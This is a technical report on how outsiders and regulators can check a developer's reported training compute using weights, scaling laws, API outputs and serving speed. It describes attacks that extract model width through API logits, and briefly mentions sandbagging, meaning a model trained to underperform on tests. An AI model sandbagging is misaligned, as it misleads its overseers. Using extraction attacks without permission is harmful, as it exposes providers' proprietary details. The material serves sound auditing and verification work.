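# Checking reported training compute against model weights, capabilities and scaling laws

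## What can a finished model say about its training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. This unit is easily confused with operations per second, which chip makers use to advertise speed. One Nvidia A100 processor running at peak speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these processors a week. In practice it would take more processors, because real runs fall well short of peak speed.

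Training compute matters because more of it has generally meant a more capable model, and lawmakers use it as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Developers calculate the figure themselves, and leading developers usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders guess. In two cases Anthropic corrected the guesses about its Claude models, and outsiders had to take the corrections on trust. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that the guesses had generally been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's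 Shortform*, noted that the figure includes training after the main run, and a reply pointed out that "most" allows the strongest models to exceed it. The earlier correction came in early 2025. Willison (2025) relays it from the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Anthropic had told that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model.

A regulator can do more than that, since it can demand records. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose asking for two estimates, one from the hardware and its hours of use and one from the model's size and data, and checking whether they agree. They concede that this cannot detect fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to both. Records from a cloud company would be more independent, though less so where the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or closely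 tied. Monitoring built into the chips would be stronger still, but in 2025 the technology did not exist. The finished model is a different sort of evidence, because an outsider may be able to measure its size and performance without asking the developer for anything.

### What training consists of

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a description of how to combine them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model. Held-out loss is the model's average error on text outside the training data, so lower is better.

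Everything after that is post-training. Some of it is fine-tuning on chosen examples, and some is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. So the base model's loss is evidence about pretraining compute, but not about the compute used in post-training.

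Models also differ in the share of their parameters they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some, so its active parameters (the ones used for any one token) may be a small fraction of the total.

### The rule of six

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying a list of numbers, which represents a token, by a table of parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses this count and multiplies it by three to include the backward pass, the part of training that traces the error back through the model.

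Why three? *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets out the arithmetic for a single layer with n parameters. Running a token forward through the layer costs 2n operations. Going backward, the computer needs two separate products of the same size. One works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the layer below can continue the calculation, and costs 2n. The other works out how the error depends on each of the layer's own parameters, so that the program knows which way to adjust them, and costs another 2n. That makes 6n per token. Adding up over all the layers and all the tokens gives

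C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A token counts each time the model trains on it: *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), which follows the same convention, counts a token twice if two passes over the data include it. D can therefore be much larger than the developer's collection of text.

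The rule's best-known omission is part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. This part grows with the length of the text, and the parameter count doesn't reflect it. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for a model of the usual proportions, the omitted compute as a fraction of the rule's answer is the text length divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list that represents each token). A dense model of 100 billion parameters might have 83 layers and a width of 10,000. Including the omitted compute would then raise the rule's answer by about 7 per cent for texts of 8,000 tokens and double it for texts of 120,000 tokens.

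Long texts were a small part of the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5 per cent of the training on texts of 131,000. For this model, Erben and colleagues found that the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. For pretraining, then, the formula is a minor source of error, and the main difficulty is knowing what to put into it.

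The 6ND formula also omits computation that supports training but isn't part of the training passes. When a model learns from its own answers, it first has to generate them, at 2 operations per parameter per token. When it learns from a larger "teacher" model, the teacher has to process the text as well. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* adds a separate term for each. Whether such terms belong in the reported total is partly a matter of convention, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method. They argued for counting pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning then usually took about 1 per cent as much compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the compute for generating private synthetic data, even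 discarded samples. Honest reports for the same model could therefore give different totals, and the gap has presumably widened since 2024 as reinforcement learning has grown.

### A claim just under the line

Suppose that a developer reports a dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens. The model is invented, but the numbers are of a realistic size. The rule gives

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

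which is just under a threshold of 10^25. The true figure need only be 1.4 times the reported one for the model to have crossed. It would cross if the developer had really used 16.7 trillion tokens, or if the model really had 139 billion parameters, or if the report left out 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and synthetic data. None of these would be a gross distortion. The Commission's guidelines themselves accept estimates with a margin of 30 per cent, which would stretch 7.2 × 10^24 to 9.4 × 10^24, still a little short of the line.

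An outsider who tests this claim will get an implied compute, which is the training compute estimated from a particular check, and an error factor, which is the multiple by which that estimate may be too high or too low. If a check with an error factor of 3 landed exactly on the reported figure, the true compute could still be anywhere from 2.4 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the check would not show whether the model crossed the threshold. The error factor would have to be below about 1.4 to settle that for this model. For a model whose developer reports 10^23 FLOP, a factor of 10 would be enough to rule out a crossing.

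### What an outsider can measure

How far a check can go depends on the access the developer gives. Some developers let anyone download the weights. Others keep the weights and sell access through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes in text and returns the model's output. For an unreleased model, the only evidence may be the scores the developer has published.

| Access | Open to measurement | Left to inference or trust |
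|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Total and active parameters; loss on any chosen text; benchmark scores | Number of training tokens; compute of post-training |
| API | Benchmark scores; speed and price of answers; sometimes the probabilities of output tokens | Parameters; training tokens; in most cases the loss |
| Published scores only | Nothing directly | Everything, including how the developer ran the tests |

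The number of training tokens is in the right-hand column throughout. Someone with the weights can count the parameters, which gives N in 6ND, but the weights contain no record of D, the number of tokens used in training. In the example, an outsider could count the extra 39 billion parameters but would have to infer the extra 4.7 trillion tokens from their effects.

Even when weights are downloadable, developers often release only the post-trained model. Post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text, so the released model's loss is not a reliable measure of the base model's. With an API, evaluators also can't be sure what they are testing, and Erben and colleagues warn that the model under evaluation may not be the one the public gets.

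### From performance back to compute

When the training tokens cannot be counted, researchers have to estimate their number from the model's performance, using a scaling law. This is a formula fitted to results from a series of models. Researchers train models of increasing size by the same methods, record each model's parameters, tokens and compute, and measure its loss on held-out data. The loss falls along a curve smooth enough that developers extend it to forecast the loss of models much larger than any in the series.

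An outsider can also use the same curve in reverse, to find the compute at which it reaches a measured loss. If the parameter count is known, a law that treats parameters and tokens separately can be solved for the number of training tokens, which the weights do not contain. Benchmark scores can replace loss, since they tend to rise as loss falls, and they are available for many more models. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a reversed scaling law to spot-check models that providers report as clearly below the threshold. These models seem the right place to start, because even a coarse estimate can be informative for them.

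Estimating compute from loss is harder than predicting loss from compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small error in the loss causes a large error in the compute estimate. The scaling curve also depends on the methods and data used to train the models it was fitted to. A developer with better methods and data will reach the same loss with less compute, so the estimate will be too high even if the developer's report is truthful.

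Post-training can also make compute estimates based on capabilities too high. Heim and Koessler point out that the established scaling laws describe only pretraining, while later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining but seems to have added far more capability per operation than further pretraining would have. Placing such a model's scores on a curve fitted to ordinary models would give a compute estimate well above the real figure.

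### False claims and surprising ones

If the example model's weights hold 139 billion parameters rather than the reported 100 billion, the report is false, however the model was trained. A report can also contradict itself. If the developer stated 100 billion dense parameters, 12 trillion tokens and a total of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, at least one of the three figures would have to be wrong for any ordinary training run, and a reader could tell without access to the model.

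Suppose the parameter count is right, but the model predicts text better than any known model trained with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This makes the reported compute implausible but doesn't disprove it. The developer may have used 20 trillion tokens, but it may equally have used cleaner data, a better design, or a large teacher model whose own training isn't included in the total. The proper response is to ask for an explanation or records. Checks based on scaling laws can rarely justify more than such a request, whereas counting parameters can directly contradict a reported figure.

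A regulator who infers training compute from a model's capability could suspect a truthful report. If Anthropic's figures are right, outsiders who estimated the Claude models' compute this way put it too high. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

Whether a report understates or overstates compute also matters. Regulators worry mainly about understatement, since a provider can escape duties by reporting too little. An understated report makes a model look too good for its compute. The developer can always credit superior methods, though that explanation becomes less plausible as the gap widens. A developer could also hide an understatement by sandbagging, which means training the model to do worse on tests than it is able to, but a commercial model would then lose scores that help to sell it. Overstatement, which might be meant to impress investors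 or rivals, makes a model look too weak for its compute. Performance can hardly refute an overstated figure, because a badly run project can waste any amount of compute.

Even thorough checks against the model would miss some violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes a false declaration from an honest declaration of something that breaks the rules. Measurements of a model can only help show whether a declaration is false. They also help little with a model that its developer has never shown to anyone.

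### How Epoch AI estimates an unreported figure

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the research group fills in missing compute figures in its public database of notable models. The group uses the developer's own figure where there is one. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations with the 6ND rule, including only the active experts for a mixture of experts. If it can't do that, it multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip at an assumed 30 per cent gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The two methods tend to agree, and Erben and colleagues cite a comparison in which they differed by at most a factor of 2. Both methods require information about the training run that someone has to disclose or leak.

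When even those are missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It combines these estimates with what it knows about the developer's resources. Better methods can distort the estimates, so it may fit the curve only to comparable models. For leading language models of 2024, it used only those at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

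Epoch AI gives each entry an uncertainty label, defined as a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is labelled "Speculative" because the estimate rests on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time, and the top of its interval is nearly a thousand times the bottom. The labels are broad categories rather than measured errors. A figure reported directly by the developer also gets "Confident", with a note that it has little room for error. An entry for the 100-billion-parameter model could be labelled "Confident" and still leave it unclear whether the model is above or below 10^25.

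Epoch AI also advises leaving its benchmark-derived compute figures out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute, since including them would mean partly comparing scores with themselves. For the same reason, the curve used to check a developer's report has to come from models whose compute is known from other evidence. For most of those models, that evidence is their own developers' reports.

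## How many parameters do released weights show?

If a model's weights are downloadable, an outsider can count its parameters, which gives N, one of the two unknowns in the rule 6ND. A weight file stores the parameters as tensors, which are tables of numbers with one or more dimensions. To count the parameters, one multiplies each tensor's dimensions together and adds up the results. A 10,000 by 40,000 tensor, for example, holds 400 million parameters.

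Counting a model's parameters doesn't require downloading the whole model. Many developers publish their weights in the safetensors format, where each file begins with a header listing every tensor's name, number type and dimensions. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, a guide from a company that hosts openly released models, includes a short script that fetches the first 8 bytes of a file, which give the header's length, and then only the header. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, the parameters in all the tensors add up to 176,247,271,424.

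A raw sum can include entries that are not trained parameters. For the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the header adds up to 137 million, about 10 per cent more than the model's 124 million parameters. Each of the 12 layers has a fixed 1,024 by 1,024 table that stops the model from looking at later tokens, and together they account for the excess. The tensor names identify these tables, so a reader can leave them out of the count.

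### Dense models

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers that usually have the same shape. In the standard version, each layer has four attention tables of width × width. It also has two tables of width × four times the width, which process each token separately and make up the feed-forward block. Adding these gives 12 × width² per layer, so

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

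*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* estimates a model's parameter count, excluding its vocabulary tables, as 12 × layers × width². For BLOOM, which has 70 layers and a width of 14,336, this gives 172.6 billion. Adding the 3.6 billion parameters in its vocabulary table brings the total within 0.01 per cent of the count from the file header. The factor of 12 may be somewhat off for newer designs, whose weight matrices have different proportions, but adding up the parameters listed in the file still gives an exact count.

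The invented model from the previous section has 83 layers and a width of 10,000, which gives 99.6 billion parameters. A model with 139 billion parameters and the same width would need about 116 layers, and the header would list every layer.

Some parameters require much less arithmetic than others. A language model starts by looking up each token in a vocabulary table, called the embedding, which takes almost no arithmetic (Epoch AI counts it as zero). It ends by multiplying its result by a table of the same size to score every possible next token, which takes the usual two operations per parameter. Some models use one table for both steps, but in models that store two, the embedding table adds to the parameter count while adding almost no compute.

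Embedding tables hardly affect the parameter count of a large model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a width of 10,000, each table holds 1.3 billion parameters, or about 1 per cent of the example model. In the smallest GPT-2, the table makes up 31 per cent. *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the embedding begins to dominate the count as models shrink but adds negligible compute to a forward pass.

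Researchers also disagree about whether to count embeddings. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* excluded them, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study included them. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), ignoring them can bias estimates for small models. A parameter count used in a scaling law should therefore follow the convention used to fit that law.

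Attention poses the opposite problem, because part of its arithmetic uses no parameters. This extra compute depends on the length of the training texts, which the weight file doesn't record. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines seem to contain a mistake about when it is negligible. They treat it as negligible when a model's number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which the guidelines cite for the 6ND rule, compares the model's width, rather than its number of parameters, with one twelfth of the input length. Practically every language model meets the Commission's condition, including a 100-billion-parameter model training on texts of 120,000 tokens, for which attention doubles the compute.

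### Kimi K2: total and active parameters

For a mixture of experts, the choice between total and active parameters matters far more than any of these corrections. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 1.04 trillion total parameters, 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens.

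An outsider can check the first two figures. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of a later release with the same architecture, includes a configuration file with all the dimensions. The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. In 60 of the layers, the feed-forward block consists of 384 separate experts, each made of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters. A small component called a router picks 8 of the 384 for each token, and one further expert, the shared expert, processes every token. Multiplying out the dimensions gives:

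| Part of the model | Parameters stored (billions) | Parameters that do arithmetic for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 384 routed experts in each of 60 layers | 1,014.7 | 21.1 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Routers and the one dense feed-forward block | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 1,026 | 31.7 |

The total is 1.3 per cent below the reported 1.04 trillion. The gap is roughly the size of one layer of experts (17 billion parameters), so Moonshot may have counted a layer that the release lacks, but the technical report gives no breakdown. The reported active count falls between the 31.7 billion I get without the lookup table and the 32.9 billion with it.

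Putting the two reported counts into the rule gives very different answers:

active: 6 × (32.6 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

total: 6 × (1.04 × 10^12) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is correct, because each token requires arithmetic only in the experts that process it. That figure is less than a third of the European threshold of 10^25, while the second is nearly ten times the threshold. The other corrections are too small to close that gap. Moonshot trained mostly on texts of 4,096 tokens, for which attention adds 8 to 16 per cent, depending on whether you count comparisons that the model discards. The technical report also describes 460 billion tokens of late training, which may already be included in the 15.5 trillion and would otherwise add at most 3 per cent.

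This mistake would be easy to make when following the Commission's guidelines, because they define the parameter count in their formula as the total number. That is right for the dense models they offer the formula for, but 32 times too high for Kimi K2. Using the total would also put A.X K2, a South Korean model, on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It has 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters and trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). That makes 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the active count and 3.5 × 10^25 by the total. The potential error is growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which an estimated 50 billion are active, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, so using the total would inflate the compute estimate 56-fold.

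Total parameters do affect performance. Kimi K2 has 54 per cent more parameters in total than DeepSeek-V3, a similar Chinese model, but 13 per cent fewer active ones, so it needs less arithmetic per token. Moonshot chose this design after small-scale experiments in which adding experts lowered the loss while the number of active parameters stayed the same. Models with 48 experts for every one used per token needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given loss than models with 8 for every one used.

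The active parameter count is also harder to verify than the total. The tensors show 384 experts per layer, but the number that process each token is a setting in the configuration file. If a developer trained such a model with 16 experts per token and then published a setting of 8, the true active count would be about 53 billion, and the training compute would be about 1.7 times what an outsider would calculate. The model would presumably predict text better with the setting raised to 16, so an evaluator could test for this by measuring the loss at several settings.

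### When an exact count misleads

The weight file describes the model at the end of training, but the rule assumes that the model stayed the same size throughout. Several common techniques change the model's size during training.

Pruning makes a smaller model out of a larger one. The developer removes whole layers or narrows the weight matrices, then trains the smaller model for a while to recover lost performance. *TraceNAS* (2026), a paper on pruning methods, includes figures for Sheared LLaMA. Its developers cut a Llama 2 model from 6.7 billion parameters to 2.7 billion, then trained it on about 50 billion more tokens. It averaged 62.6 on eight benchmarks, against 70.2 for the original. By the 6ND rule, the recovery training took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Meta had trained the original on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. A calculation from the small model's size and its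 own training tokens therefore misses about 99 per cent of the compute used to produce it.

This is typical of the technique. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) reports that Minitron, a pruning method from Nvidia, shrinks models by a factor of 2 to 4 using less than 3 per cent of the original pretraining data. Training the smaller model would then take at most about 1.5 per cent of the original's compute. Some of the additional training is done on the large model, so the smaller model's size doesn't reflect it either. *UniComp* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Minitron model made from Llama 3.1 was trained on about 94 billion tokens, after another 100 billion were used to adapt the large model.

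The example model's developer could have trained a model of 200 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, using 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and then pruned it by half. The weights would still show the 100 billion parameters in the report. The Commission's guidelines would require the developer to include the larger model's compute, because the smaller model inherits the larger one's weights. If the smaller model had started from scratch and only learned from the larger one's outputs (distillation), the developer could leave that compute out.

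Converting a dense model into a mixture of experts tends to cause the opposite error, an overestimate of compute. The developer copies the feed-forward block several times, adds a router, and continues training so that the copies diverge. Suppose someone did this to the 100-billion-parameter model after 12 trillion tokens, with eight copies of each block and two in use for each token. Feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters, so the result would have about 567 billion total and 167 billion active parameters. Training on another 2 trillion tokens would bring the total compute to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who multiplied the final active count by all 14 trillion tokens would get 1.4 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

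In practice a new model may inherit only a little from an old one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a move from a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters to one with 250 billion. Changes in the architecture ruled out copying most of the old weights, so only about 2.3 per cent of the new model's parameters, or some 6 billion, started from the earlier model's values. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute behind inherited weights counts, but the guidelines don't specify how much of the earlier run's compute to count when so small a fraction is inherited. The text arguably permits counting all of it, which seems excessive to me only because most of the earlier run's weights were not reused.

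Some developers add layers partway through training. If the example model had only half its layers for the first 6 trillion tokens, the real compute would be 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than an estimate based on its final size.

Merging doesn't change the parameter count, because it averages the weights of several trained models into a single model, as Wolfe explains in *Model Merging*. Three separately trained models of 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens each would represent 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but their average would be the same size as any one of them. That is an extreme case. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* reports gains from averaging checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. When the checkpoints come from a single run, there is no additional training compute to count. The guidelines count the training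 of all the merged weights, but an outsider can't tell from the file size how many runs there were.

Reduced precision can distort the parameter count. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with 16-bit arithmetic but released the weights as 8-bit numbers, so the files are about half the size one might expect. The files of a later version, listed in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, total roughly 600 gigabytes. Assuming two bytes per parameter would give 300 billion parameters, but the model is built on Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6*. Counting from the tensors' dimensions usually avoids this error, though some formats pack several small numbers into one larger one, and then the dimensions need correcting too. Precision doesn't change the compute total, because both the Commission and Epoch AI count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

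### From parameters to tokens

If a model kept the same size throughout training, its parameter count can be used to calculate how many tokens it would need to reach a given amount of compute. Kimi K2, with 32.6 billion active parameters, would need about 51 trillion pretraining tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the number Moonshot reports. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that its pretraining stayed below 10^25 FLOP, even without a precise token estimate. The margin is smaller for the 100-billion-parameter model, which would need 16.7 trillion tokens and was reportedly trained on 12 trillion.

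The parameter count doesn't directly show which token figure is true, and any traces of training length in the weights are indirect. Moonshot's later model Kimi K2.5, for example, uses Kimi K2 as its backbone, with the same 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters, and adds about 0.4 billion for processing images, according to Lockwood, in *Kimi K2.5*. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which has entries on much later models, puts K2.5's pretraining at about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. If those came on top of the original 15.5 trillion, as the shared backbone suggests, the cumulative compute roughly doubled, to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the language model's parameter count stayed the same.

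## What do an API's outputs, speed and price reveal about model size?

If a developer keeps a model's weights private and sells access through an API, outsiders can't get the parameter count from the weight files and must estimate it from the API's outputs, speed and price. The token probabilities that some APIs return can give the model's width exactly. Response times and prices depend on more of the model than its width, but they also depend on how the provider runs the model and what it decides to charge.

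### Width from output probabilities

A language model's layers produce a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The model multiplies this list by its last table of parameters, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, to get a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. It then converts the logits into probabilities.

The vocabulary is usually many times larger than the width, so the logits can't vary independently. Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 3 tokens. Its three logits are always a weighted sum of the same two rows of the table. If you plot each answer's logits as a point in three-dimensional space, all the points lie on one plane. Once you have two answers that point in different directions, every later answer is a weighted sum of those two.

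The same holds for a real model with a width of d. Stack the logits for many prompts into a table, with one row per prompt:

logits (prompts × vocabulary) = results (prompts × d) × final table (d × vocabulary)

A product like this has at most d independent rows, meaning rows that are not weighted sums of the others. The number of independent rows is the table's rank. The rank rises by one with each prompt an outsider adds, until it reaches d and stops rising.

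In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to measure commercial models. Because computers round their results, an extra row is never exactly a sum of earlier ones. The researchers therefore computed the table's singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they suddenly drop to almost zero. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the drop came at 2,048, its true width. The estimated width was off by at most one for five of six open models. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, with an estimate of 757 instead of 768, apparently because it uses only 757 of its dimensions.

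None of the commercial APIs the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already the most likely. Subtracting the bias gave the four logits relative to that token. They only had to repeat this for slightly more tokens than the model's width, not for the whole vocabulary.

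With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the method on five models the company offered in January 2024. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the gpt-3.5-turbo widths.

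Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same weakness at the same time and did publish a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 outputs and saw the singular values drop somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They took the true width to be 4,096, since developers traditionally choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have raised the rank. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number of active parameters, though it could have many more in total if it was a mixture of experts.

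The rank measurement supports an upper limit of about 4,650 on the model's width. Any more exact figure is inferred from the widths developers usually choose. A width of 4,608, for example, is a multiple of 512 and falls inside the measured range. Developers do use widths that aren't powers of two, such as Kimi K2's 7,168.

Even an exact width doesn't determine the number of layers. If the running example's model really had 139 billion parameters because of extra layers, the rank test would still give a width of 10,000. The test would reveal the larger size only if the developer had increased width and depth in proportion, which would make the width about 11,200. For a mixture of experts, width and depth are almost no guide to the total parameter count. A standard dense model with Kimi K2's width and 61 layers would have 38 billion parameters, which is fairly close to Kimi K2's 32.6 billion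 active parameters but far below its total of 1.04 trillion.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, and most commercial providers have since stopped offering the bias setting and the list of top tokens. Finlayson and colleagues had argued for keeping such features because customers could use them to audit providers. A regulator with legal powers could presumably require providers to restore them for a test that costs a few hundred dollars.

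A provider could also falsify the result. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence that adds extra rows to the final table and feeds them random noise, which made the smallest GPT-2 look 1,024 wide. This defence can only make a model look wider, which is less troubling because the regulator mainly worries about understatement. Making a model look narrower would be harder, since the provider would have to pass the results through a smaller last step and would probably lose some accuracy.

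### NightVision

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes NightVision, a method that works without the withdrawn features. It needs only the log probability of the token the model outputs and the API's response time.

With so little access, an outsider learns a token's probability only when the model produces that token, so filling in a table takes a great deal of sampling. NightVision searches for prompts that make the next token hard to predict, such as odd strings of emoji, Braille or Arabic characters, and sets the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are) to 2. It then samples each prompt up to a million times. Different prompts produce different tokens, so it discards prompts and tokens until the remaining table has no gaps. If the number of remaining tokens exceeds the model's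 width, the rank argument applies as before. The singular values are noisier than in the earlier method, and NightVision rounds its estimate to a multiple of 128.

For the number of layers, NightVision uses the time to the first token. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can output anything, and with a very long prompt most of this work is attention, whose arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length. Ellis and colleagues model the delay as

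time ≈ α + β × layers × width × length²

They find α and β by timing open models whose dimensions they know. For an unknown model, they time prompts of several lengths, plug in the width from the first stage and solve for the number of layers. They then multiply out the dimensions to get a parameter count, using the proportions of Meta's Llama models by default.

In a test of this method on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23 per cent on average. It was exact for 4 models and within 10 per cent for 12, but the worst estimates were off by 49 to 64 per cent. For models above 3 billion parameters, the average errors in estimated depth and parameter count were both within about 53 per cent. For smaller models, these errors were often over 100 per cent, because attention doesn't dominate the models' response time.

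The 53 per cent figure assumes that the true width is known. When Ellis and colleagues used their own width estimates for the larger models, with a budget of about 800 billion tokens, the average error in the parameter count was about 65 per cent. An estimate that is 65 per cent too low is just over a third of the true count, so the method is far too imprecise to tell a model with 100 billion parameters from one with 139 billion.

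The method is also very expensive. The median budget was 4 × 10^11 tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Getting within 30 per cent of the true width took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method of Carlini and colleagues would have needed. Generating the median number of tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1 per cent of its reported training compute. Even that many tokens might not be enough, since the model's width of 10,000 is more than twice that of the widest model tested. If sampling stops too soon, the rank is still rising and the estimated width is too low, as it was for Llama 3.1 8B, so a test with too few tokens would tend to underestimate the size of a large model.

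The timing stage has a different weakness, because β depends on the chips, software and number format as well as the model. One value fitted most of the open models reasonably well, but Qwen 3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, needed a different one. Ellis and colleagues have not tested the timing estimates across varied serving setups, and a commercial provider's setup is normally secret. The parameter formula also treats the model as dense. Given Kimi K2's exact width and depth and the default proportions, it would estimate about 43 billion parameters, which is a third more than the model's active count and one twenty-fourth of its total.

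### Why large models generate text slowly

The speed at which chips read memory gives another way to estimate a model's size. A model generates one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. For each new token, the chips have to fetch every active parameter from memory. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, reports that Nvidia's H100 chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory. That is about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second. The same chip can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so reading a parameter takes roughly 300 times as long as using it once.

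For a dense model on one chip, with b users' requests processed together, Erdil writes the time per token as the larger of two terms:

reading: bytes per parameter × N / memory bandwidth

arithmetic: 2 × N × b / operations per second

With few requests, reading the weights from memory limits speed, so the speed a user sees is inversely proportional to N. At one byte per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter model fills 100 gigabytes, which would take 30 milliseconds to read at an H100's memory bandwidth. The model wouldn't fit on one H100, but eight reading in parallel would take 3.75 milliseconds. The chips also exchange intermediate results in every layer, which adds about 1.2 milliseconds by Erdil's rough formula. The total is about 5 milliseconds per token, or 200 tokens per second. A model with 139 billion parameters and 116 layers would generate about 145 tokens per second.

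So an outsider who knew that the provider used eight H100s and one-byte parameters could tell the two models apart. Without that knowledge, speed might not distinguish them, because the provider could have quantized the larger model, storing each parameter in fewer bits and reducing the reading time in proportion. At 4 bits per parameter, the 139-billion-parameter model would generate about 230 tokens per second, faster than the smaller one.

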